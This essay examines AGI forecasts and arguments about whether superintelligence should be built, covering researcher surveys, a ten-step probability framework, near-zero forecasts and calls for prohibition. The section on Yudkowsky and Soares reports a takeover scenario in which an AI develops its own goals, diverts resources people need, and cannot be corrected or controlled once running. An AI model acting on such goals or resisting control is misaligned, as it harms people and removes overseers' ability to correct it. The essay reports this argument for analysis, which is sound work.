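Suppose there is a 2% chance of someone building AGI in any year, as long as nobody has built it already. The chance that nobody builds it for *n* years running is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance that it arrives within *n* years is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

A 2% chance of AGI each year comes to about 10% over 5 years, 64% over 50 and 87% over 100. AGI becomes more likely than not after 35 years. Two people who accept the 2% could therefore disagree about whether AGI is likely and both be right, because one is thinking of the next five years and the other of the next fifty.

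In real research, the yearly chance of success isn't constant. It probably rises as knowledge and money accumulate, and it could fall if progress stalls. But the conversion is still a useful check on a forecast, because people who give a tiny probability for one date often haven't considered what it implies about later dates.

The word "unlikely" doesn't refer to a fixed probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used it for a chance of between 10% and 40% in a survey question about whether users will be able to learn the true reasons for an AI's choices. Someone else might keep the word for a chance of one in a hundred, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to prepare for machine intelligence.

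### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The survey by Grace and colleagues is the largest of its kind. In October 2023 they collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine would count even if nobody adopted it. They also told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the forecasts are conditional and leave out whatever chance respondents gave to a war or a collapse of research.

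Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50% point was 2060. Individual curves varied widely, so 2047 does not represent a consensus among researchers.

A second group, drawn from the same pool of researchers and given the same instruction about feasibility, answered a question about "full automation of labor". This is when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Their average forecast reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than the first group's. That is very odd, because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too.

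Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the cause. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some may also have taken the question to be about when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction. Professional analysts have made that mistake too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, write that full automation in this survey requires economic deployment as well as capability, which the question expressly rules out. (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and the human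 authors checked and revised it.)

The form of the question mattered even when the definition stayed the same. Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others gave the chance for a fixed year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a third estimate, with a median of 19 years. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it, and projected that rate forward.

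A writer can accurately cite the survey's 2116 date to say that AI researchers consider AGI unlikely by 2050, or its 2047 date to say the opposite. I don't trust either date much, because an average that moves by decades when the wording changes can't reflect a firm belief.

On average, the survey's respondents also gave an even chance that within 27 years AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than three years after the survey.

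### What 76% of researchers doubted

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025, along with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Scaling up means using more data, more computing power and larger models of existing kinds.

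The claim that scaling is unlikely to produce AGI is about a method and includes no date. A respondent could call scaling very unlikely to work and still expect AGI within five years, because someone might find a better method. The claim also doesn't mean that AGI is impossible. According to a chapter on robots and other embodied systems in the same AAAI (2025) report, there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building agents that perform at a human level or beyond.

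The 76% may also come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, for example, and the report warns of self-selection in those answers.

Some journalists reported the claim accurately. An article from the news agency AFP in Fortune (2025) quoted the phrase "scaling up current approaches" and said that most respondents thought this was unlikely to produce AGI. It also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI. LeCun doubts this method, but he thinks other designs can reach human-level AI.

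Other headlines changed the claim. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* drops the word "scaling", so the models themselves seem to be the problem. But a method that isn't enough by itself can still be part of a successful design, and "dead end" implies that it can't. The article also describes the question as one about large language models, although the survey's wording covered all current approaches. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End* extends the verdict to the industry's spending. Whether that money is well spent also depends on what companies can earn from systems that fall short of AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* is the mildest of these headlines, but "wrong path" still suggests that researchers will have to abandon their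 current approach.

These headlines mention only one way of reaching AGI and say that it fails. A reader could easily conclude that AGI is impossible, or at least far off, but none of the headlines says so.

The survey had separate questions about what researchers should do. According to the technology site The Decoder, 70% opposed halting AGI research until people have a way to fully control such systems. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes the majority as people who either do not support a halt or believe that nobody could enforce one. These objections differ, because someone who thinks a halt is unenforceable may still want one. According to a forum post by van der Weij, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly.

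Most respondents doubted that scaling would work, most did not support a halt to AGI research, and most did not want AGI to be the priority. None of these answers follows from the others.

### Under 1% by 2043

In 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on AI forecasts. The judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that the chance was 0.4%. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and they interpret the contest as requiring that it be in large-scale use by 2043. They split this outcome into ten required steps, estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the probabilities.

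| Step, by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
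| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The table contains several forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that people invent the algorithms at 60%, so they think the central scientific problem will probably be solved by 2043. Most of the fall from 60% to 0.4% comes from cost, robots, factories and politics. If AGI means a machine that can do human intellectual work, it doesn't need robots, and an expensive one would still count. A number much nearer the top of the table is a better forecast for that kind of AGI.

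The regulation step counts a world where governments stop the technology as one where it fails to arrive. This is correct for an all-things-considered forecast, but it means the 0.4% does not measure technical difficulty. Without that step the product would be about 0.6%, and without any of the last five it would be about 1.1%, so the "<1%" in the title depends on including some risk of derailment.

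Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the main objection, that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps with an 80% chance each give only 11%. The multiplication is valid if each probability is conditional on the steps before it, but people find such probabilities hard to estimate. Suppose a traveller has a 50% chance of finding their passport and a 50% chance of finding their ticket. If the two are in the same bag, the chance of finding both is 50%, not 25%. Similarly, a world that has invented AGI's algorithms has a new source of engineers to design chips and robots, and a strong reason to build factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this, and they did raise their estimates for chips and power plants. But they were pessimistic about AI speeding up hardware research, and much of their 16% estimate for running costs depends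 on that judgement.

The other danger is leaving out alternative routes. If some of the steps aren't required, multiplying the probabilities of all of them gives too low an estimate. They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover most routes. That is plausible for chips and power, but less so for a separate invention that lets machines learn faster than people, because good enough algorithms might already make that possible.

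They nevertheless write that AGI is possible and likely, that it may threaten humanity's existence, and that they are investing their careers in AI. Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time.

### Two posts that come close to "never"

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%. The forum is for people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. The post defines general intelligence by the ability to learn quickly from little data. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the computer game StarCraft II, needed 60,000 years of simulated practice and a large set of human games to reach the top league. A professional player needs 23 years on a generous estimate, which makes the human more than 2,500 times faster at learning the game.

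The writer calls accounts of how today's systems could become AGI by 2032 "impossible", and gives several reasons. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) by as much again as companies already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. AI models can't learn from video the way they learn from text. There is hardly any training data for many skills, such as psychotherapy. And a system that needs so many examples can't keep up when the world changes.

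These obstacles are all practical, although the post labels them "physically", "technologically" and "practically" impossible. No law of nature prevents people from generating more electricity or training a model more efficiently. The writer more or less accepts this, saying of the video problem that "everything will be solved eventually, barring catastrophe". So "impossible" here means that nobody can get from current systems to AGI with this method by this date. That claim may be right, but it supports a forecast about AGI only if no other method arrives in time.

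The forecast is harder to defend given a footnote in which the writer says the point about video is that "we have no idea when it will be solved", not that a solution within seven years is extremely unlikely. Someone with no idea when a problem will be solved can't be more than 99.9% sure that it won't be solved in seven years. If the rate stayed constant, a 0.1% chance over seven years would mean a 1.4% chance over a century, and arrival would not become more likely than not for nearly 5,000 years. The writer evidently doesn't believe that, having allowed that the knowledge might come soon or might take much longer than 100 years. The rate would therefore have to rise steeply at some point after 2032, and the writer gives no reason why it wouldn't rise sooner.

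One of the post's arguments, which was meant to show a fundamental limit, failed within a year. The writer asked why the trillions of words that language models had produced did not include one correct and novel idea in any scientific field, and doubted that even a million times more data and computing would produce one. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists what AI systems helped to produce in ten days of November 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and many solved conjectures in combinatorics, some of which a 16-year-old generated with AI on a laptop. According to VentureBeat, human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, so the post's point about adapting to a changing world is still open.

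Another post on the same forum, entered for an earlier prize in 2022, argued that the chance of AGI by 2043 should be close to zero. It ruled out possible approaches one by one and concluded that there would be no AGI by then. It claimed that neural networks alone will not produce AGI, because human thought relies on systems of explicit rules, like the grammar of a programming language, which networks can only imitate. On this view, adding symbols that the network generates itself will not help, and apparently neither will adding classical rules. The evidence included the failure of GPT-3, an early language model, to recognize that "A and B" implies A, but AI systems now write long formal proofs that computers check line by line.

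Arguing by elimination works only if the list of options is complete, and nobody has a complete list of ways to build an intelligent machine. The writer also said that nobody could tell whether AGI was 10 or 500 years away. Ten years from 2022 is well before 2043, so this contradicts a near-zero probability of AGI by 2043. Both posts make the same mistake of treating a strong argument that one method will fail, together with ignorance about the others, as grounds for great confidence that nothing will work.

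### The newest forecasts

By the end of 2026 some well-informed people were giving very different numbers. On November 25, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). Legg has used the phrase to mean an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is for a more demanding kind of AGI, and Brockman and Huang said in September that AGI was already here.

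Different definitions probably explain only part of the gap between Legg's 65% and the forum post's 0.1%. A machine that could do most of what a typical person can do, but needed thousands of examples to learn a new game, would meet Legg's standard and fail the forum post's. But Sarma and colleagues found that even when people share a definition, they often reach very different conclusions, despite having similar training, working in the same organization and using the same data.

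Track records might help to choose between forecasters, but nobody has a record of correct forecasts about AGI itself. For smaller milestones, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. The general public and AI researchers also underestimated it, though the researchers came closer. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly. What they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. If the same ratio held for Hassabis's forecast, AGI would arrive in two to nine years. But this extrapolates a long way from six-month predictions, and company leaders gain from optimism however well their past forecasts scored.

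Optimists have also been badly wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recall that several large car companies promised highly automated cars by 2021 and did not deliver them. For 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues asked researchers about in both 2016 and 2023, the 2023 forecasts gave earlier dates for three and later dates for 15. The recent surprises are a good reason to raise a very low estimate of the probability of AGI by the 2030s, but a weaker reason to adopt any particular high estimate, since nobody knows how much of the remaining work toward AGI these milestones cover.

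### How a proof becomes a probability

A sound argument that machine intelligence is impossible would make its probability zero. But a person who believes such an argument should allow for the chance that it contains a mistake, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how. They were writing about catastrophes, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, but the reasoning applies to any event that experts call impossible. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

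P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. An expert's calculation supplies only P(X | A). Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the report is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of the disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, and the real risk is about a thousand times what the report says.

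For a proof of impossibility P(X | A) is zero, so only the second term remains. Take someone who is 95% sure that one of the arguments against AGI is sound, and who would otherwise give AGI a 40% chance by 2050. Their credence should be

0 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02.

So at least a 2% chance remains. The chance is higher if the argument shows only that AGI is very difficult, because then the first term isn't zero either. With 99% trust in the argument, the minimum is 0.4%, and with 80% trust it is 8%.

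Ord and colleagues cite a 2007 estimate by Cokol, Iossifov and others, based on retractions in a database of biomedical papers, that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be withdrawn if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never withdrawn, so this is a lower bound on the share that are flawed. To judge how much trust an argument deserves, Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately at its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. In the theorem about Dr. Ingenia, for example, the theory is standard computer science and the calculations may be perfect, but Guerzhoy objects to the model, which treats human behaviour as if it could be any distribution at all. The arguments from Gödel and from complex systems are also weakest where they apply mathematics to the mind or the machine, so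 checking the mathematics again would do little to raise anyone's trust in them.

The 40% also needs a date, because it is the forecast the person would make without the argument. It may rise towards 100% for later dates, but the total can never exceed the chance that the argument is unsound. Someone with 95% trust in a proof of impossibility should therefore give AGI no more than a 5% chance, however many centuries they allow. Someone who merely thinks progress is slow, and gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving each year, has no such limit, and their forecast eventually approaches 100%. Two people can give the same low probability for 2035 but very different ones for 2200, because only one of them thinks AGI is probably impossible.

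A second argument lowers the remainder if its flaws are unrelated to those of the first. If each argument deserves 95% trust, both fail only one time in 400, and the remainder falls from 2% to 0.1%. But the arguments in the last section can't be combined this way. Searle's is not about what machines can do, so if Lucas's or van Rooij's argument fails, Searle's can't support its conclusion.

The formula also applies to confident forecasts that stop short of impossibility. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the ten-step framework of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is sound, and would otherwise give transformative AGI by 2043 a 20% chance. The reader's credence should then be about 2.4%, six times the framework's estimate of 0.4%, and most of it comes from doubt about the framework. The formula also tempers overconfident optimism. Someone who has 95% trust in an argument that AGI is certain by 2050,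 and would otherwise give it a 40% chance, should have a credence of 97%.

### Why a credence of zero is different

The difference between 2% and 0.1% matters, but evidence can close it. Zero is another matter. The usual rule for revising beliefs, Bayes' theorem, is easiest to follow with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if X is true ÷ probability of the evidence if X is false).

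If someone gives AGI by 2040 a one-in-a-million chance and then sees a result that is a thousand times more likely if AGI is coming by then than if it isn't, their credence should rise to about one in a thousand. A second, independent result of the same strength should raise it to about one half. Someone who starts at exactly zero will stay there whatever results they see, even if they apply Bayes' rule perfectly, because zero times any number is zero.

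If a working machine appears, people who gave machine intelligence a probability of zero have to deny that the machine is what it seems to be, or admit that their starting probability was wrong and choose a new one, which Bayes' rule gives them no way to do. Statisticians call the advice to avoid this problem Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that it was mistaken. Ord and colleagues make the same point with their formula. An event can have a probability above zero even when a report concludes that it is impossible, because the report may be wrong.

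A person can reasonably assign zero credence to a married bachelor, and to AGI if "machine" is defined to exclude anything that thinks. In that case, the credence concerns only how a word is used. To assign zero credence to something that someone might build, a person would have to be certain of the argument against it, of every premise, and of having understood the description correctly.

The 2022 forum post originally had "zero" in its title, and several readers objected to the number more than to the reasoning. The writer explained that the title was meant to be dramatic and changed it. Most people who say "zero chance" are probably also rounding down a small number for effect. One way to check is to ask what evidence would change their minds, since someone who is only rounding will have an answer.

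## What does it mean to say that machine intelligence should not be built?

Two people can agree that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and still disagree about whether anyone should build it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality tend to move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. A probability estimate is a statement about what is, so anyone who concludes from it that AGI should not be built has to add a premise about what is good, bad or unfair.

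Many arguments against superintelligence leave that premise out. With the premise restored, one of them would run:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die.
2. Nobody ought to do something that will kill everyone.
3. So nobody ought to build superintelligence with present methods.

The conclusion doesn't follow without line 2. Hardly anyone disputes line 2, so people rarely state it, and the forecast alone then seems to support the prohibition.

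The missing premise is easier to notice when the risk is smaller. Suppose that building superintelligence has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with cost *C*, and otherwise brings a benefit *B*. If people should simply weigh outcomes by their probability, then they shouldn't build it when

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

When the probability of catastrophe, *p*, is 10%, building the machine is wrong if the catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as success would be good. We cannot determine how bad the catastrophe would be (*C*) or how good success would be (*B*) by measuring the machine. Someone might also reject the weighing altogether because they think nobody may gamble with other people's lives without asking them. Some objections have nothing to do with risk, such as Weizenbaum's view that computers should not do certain jobs even if they can.

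People with similar worries act very differently. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reproduces several public estimates of the chance that humanity will go extinct after losing control of superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave 50% and has signed a call for a prohibition. Dario Amodei, who gave 10–25%, a figure that includes deliberate misuse, runs Anthropic, which builds some of the world's most capable models. Many people would consider even 10% a decisive reason to stop. Amodei may value the benefits more than they do, or may expect less careful people to build the technology anyway, but the estimate alone doesn't settle either point.

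### What a prohibition requires

Most moral philosophers accept some version of the principle that "ought implies can", usually credited to Immanuel Kant. A person can be obliged to do only what that person is able to do, so someone who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. Logicians write O for "it ought to be that", ◇ for "it is possible that" and ¬ for "not". For any statement *p*, the principle is then

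if O*p*, then ◇*p*.

Let *b* stand for "someone builds machine intelligence". A prohibition is O¬*b*, and the principle gives

if O¬*b*, then ◇¬*b*.

So a duty not to build requires only that *not building* is possible. It doesn't require that building is possible.

"Machine intelligence is inevitable" means ¬◇¬*b*, which contradicts ◇¬*b*. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore has to choose between calling machine intelligence inevitable and saying that people ought not to build it. "Machine intelligence is impossible" means ¬◇*b*. In that case nobody will build it whatever they do, so ◇¬*b* is true and the prohibition survives. It is merely idle, like a law against drawing round squares. (Some philosophers hold that a real duty is one a person could also break. They would say that an idle prohibition imposes no duty, but they would not say that it permits anything.)

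The effects are reversed for a duty to build. Such a duty (O*b*) requires that building be possible (◇*b*), so a proof of impossibility would defeat it, while inevitability would only make it redundant. A critic who argues that AGI is impossible is therefore arguing against the people who want to build it, and also implying that their opponents' ban is unnecessary.

The claim that machine intelligence is inevitable is an objection to the view that it should not be built only if "inevitable" means that people can't prevent it, rather than that they probably won't. Somebody will almost certainly commit a burglary in London next year, but that is not an objection to the law against burglary.

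A ban on *trying* to build something differs from a ban on building it, because people can try to do the impossible. In 1404 the English Parliament made it a felony to "multiply" gold or silver by alchemy, or to practise the craft at all. The ban on making gold prevented nothing, since no alchemist could make it, but the ban on practising alchemy still covered the furnaces, the wasted money and the fraud. Similarly, a law against AGI research would change the work of thousands of people even if AGI were impossible.

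### One company and everyone else

Whether it is possible to refrain from building AGI also depends on who is refraining, because one company may be able to while humanity as a whole can't. Suppose five companies could each build AGI, and each would carry on if the others stopped. Each company can refrain, but AGI will arrive whatever any one of them does. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, complains that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" through the idea that "if one company doesn't achieve it, another will".

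Even if others will build machine intelligence anyway, a company can still refrain, so the principle that "ought implies can" doesn't cancel its duty to do so. How much reason it has to stop depends on why building is wrong. If building is wrong only because of the result, and the result will happen anyway, one company achieves little by stopping alone. If taking part is wrong in itself, the company should stop regardless, just as a hired killer can't defend taking a contract by pointing out that another killer would have accepted it.

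Even if each company can refrain from building AGI, they may not be able to do so together. Each may need to trust that the others will stop, or an authority may have to make them. One could consistently think that every company has a duty not to build AGI, while humanity has no such duty because it has no way of acting as one. More plausibly, governments and companies would then have a duty to create a way, such as a treaty with inspections. A prohibition on everyone depends on the factual claim that a ban is possible, and the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a ban on superintelligence is possible in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

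### Harm if someone builds it

The best-known objection to building superintelligence is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claim that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They argue that a sufficiently smart AI will develop goals of its own that put it in conflict with people, and that people would lose. Amadori and colleagues explain the steps that writers of this school usually give. Most goals require energy and materials, so the system would eventually divert what people need to live. Once it was running, nobody could take back control or change its goals.

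Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict a date. They write in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, that "nobody knows right now". They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first would be ready in six years.

A low forecast therefore doesn't refute them. The chance of this catastrophe is

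P(someone builds it) × P(everyone dies, if someone builds it),

and a forecast concerns only the first factor. Take the estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, and suppose for the sake of argument that such an AGI would be superintelligent and that Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what follows. The chance of everyone dying this way by 2043 would be 0.4%, or one in 250. Few people would board an aircraft with those odds. If superintelligence is impossible, though, the first factor is zero and the objection has no practical importance.

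The real dispute is over the second factor. Supporters of what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine" agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence will come soon and be overwhelmingly powerful, but they expect its makers to keep control of it. This disagreement about control leads them to nearly the opposite conclusion, that their own side must build it first. Others doubt that AI will ever have such power. Amadori and colleagues list Yann LeCun's estimate of the chance of extinction as 0%.

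The prohibition Yudkowsky and Soares want is also less absolute than their title suggests. Their claim covers only current techniques and understanding, so it would no longer apply if researchers found a much better approach. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) observes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They also insist that its creation "can yet be prevented", which must be true for a prohibition to work.

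### Harm from trying

An objection to pursuing AGI can hold even if AGI is impossible. It may even be stronger in that case, because the sacrifices made to build AGI could never achieve their goal.

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, write that the term AGI does not refer to "any particular imminent technology", and describe the effects that belief in AGI already has. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has dismissed concern about AI's carbon emissions, arguing that AGI will eventually fix the climate. According to Hanna and Bender, the promise of AGI also helped to motivate Stargate, a vast investment in American computing infrastructure, and the US House of Representatives' 2025 vote for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. (The Senate later removed the moratorium.) Anyone can check whether belief in AGI has these effects without knowing whether AGI will ever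 exist.

The AI Now Institute includes "doing science autonomously" among the things that believers in AGI expect from programs that predict words. This example has become less convincing since AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 2026. The institute's examples from politics are stronger. It points out that solving climate change takes political will, international cooperation and material help for people who lose their homes, and a machine that was very good at science would not provide those by itself.

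The institute also argues that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing to the few companies that already control the necessary data and computing power. It cites as a precedent the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which spent a billion dollars of public money on general advances in AI and failed by its own standards. It adds that people who warn of extinction have helped the industry by making its products look all-powerful. Hanna and Bender likewise treat Yudkowsky's fears as part of the myth. Some people therefore oppose AGI partly because they reject what other opponents believe, and the two groups want different laws. A ban on superintelligence alone would not address most of the AI Now Institute's objections.

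Gebru and Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the same discriminatory attitudes persist and lead to systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power. The evidence of present harm matters more than the history, because a goal can have ugly origins and still be worth pursuing. They recommend that researchers work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, and this recommendation doesn't depend on the history. Nobody can list the normal operating conditions of a machine that is supposed to do anything anywhere, so engineers can't test it the way they test a bridge under its expected load.

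Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue from within the research community that talk of AGI worsens six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals. In a "goal lottery", luck or financial incentives lead a field to adopt a goal that its merits don't justify. They give the example of researchers neglecting neural networks for decades while the industry invested in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Another trap, "generality debt", is the habit of putting off hard decisions about what a tool is for on the ground that it will be flexible. Their argument does not depend on a forecast, and they do not ask for a ban.

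All these objections need evidence that the harms are real, that the pursuit of AGI causes them, and that its benefits don't outweigh them. Causation is probably the hardest to show, because companies would build many of the same data centres to sell ordinary AI products, and investors would pay for them. Failed projects can also have valuable by-products, as when the alchemist Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus in 1669 while trying to make gold.

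### Harm to the machines

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Metzinger worries that conscious machines might suffer, that they might one day far outnumber human beings, and that people might be unable to undo what they had started. Nobody can calculate the risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals. Metzinger considers it unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size. The year 2050 is not a forecast, and the ban could end sooner or last longer depending on what researchers learn.

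The ban rests on a factual premise that Metzinger calls "epistemic indeterminacy": nobody knows that artificial consciousness will inevitably emerge or that it never will. The ban would be pointless if conscious machines were impossible, and nobody could comply with it if they were inevitable.

Searle's Chinese room argument matters here because it bears on whether machines can suffer, although it has no bearing on forecasts of what they can do. If running a program is never enough to produce a mind, then an ordinary computer can't suffer, however well it imitates someone who does. But a person who is 95% sure that Searle is right still has to allow for a 5% chance that he is wrong, and the number of machines that might then suffer could be enormous.

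The objection also concerns consciousness more than intelligence. Metzinger notes that a conscious system of fairly low intelligence might suffer intensely. A ban on artificial consciousness would therefore rule out a suffering robot no more intelligent than a mouse, but not a superintelligence that felt nothing.

The value premise is easier to dispute than the one about killing everyone. Metzinger gives reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness. Someone who counts them equally might accept the risk of some suffering machines for the chance of many happy ones, although they would still have to guess the proportions. Metzinger also acknowledges a practical difficulty, which is that the research needed to understand artificial suffering could be the first thing to create it.

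### Doubts about the value of intelligence

The case for building AGI usually assumes that general intelligence is very good to have. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions this on evolutionary grounds. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for about 450 million years, some 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The species that survived mass extinctions tended to be small and able to eat many kinds of food, and palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. Humans have invented several ways of wiping themselves out, most of them in the last century. Klotz suspects that any general intelligence, even an AGI that shared human values, would learn to change its surroundings faster than it learned to predict the consequences.

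Much of the evidence doesn't transfer to machines. Klotz cites a finding that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have long pregnancies and small litters, but software has neither. The comparison with horseshoe crabs is between a whole group of species and a single one. No species facing a mass extinction has been able to deflect an asteroid, either. Klotz says the most compelling objection is that intelligence might prevent extinction, and replies that no species has yet shown that it can.

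The remaining argument rests on a short and worrying record, and Klotz draws the suitably modest conclusion that people who want to build AGI should have to show that its risks are manageable, instead of their opponents having to show that they aren't. Klotz says explicitly that this isn't a prohibition. Ord's interview lists a related common error, which is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

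Klotz also answers the charge of deriving an "ought" from an "is". Klotz cites the evolutionary record to weaken a factual premise in the argument that building AGI is right, not to prove that building it is wrong. Facts can weaken that premise without a moral principle. Klotz only then adds the moral principle that whoever creates a serious and irreversible risk should bear the burden of proof.

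### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, launched its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as different as Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and Steve Wozniak, who proposed the coffee test. The institute reports that more than 134,000 people had signed by the first half of 2026.

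The Statement contains no forecast, so people can sign it whether they expect superintelligence in 2028 or 2128. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could sign too, and on a natural reading a ban on "development" would still stop companies from trying to build it.

It is less clear which systems the prohibition covers. Hardin's press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The Statement's preamble, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans at *essentially all* cognitive tasks. A machine that outperformed everyone at 70% of cognitive tasks would be prohibited under the first definition but not the second. Neither definition covers the ordinary AI tools that many signatories say they want.

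The Statement rules out lifting the ban before both conditions hold, but it doesn't say that meeting them would be enough to lift it. The scientific condition depends on what scientists believe, so the ban would stay if superintelligence were safe but researchers still disagreed about that, and the condition would be met if they all wrongly believed it was safe. Because the Statement also requires public support, it would still forbid a safe superintelligence that most people didn't want. It therefore rests on a principle about who gets to decide as well as on a fear of harm.

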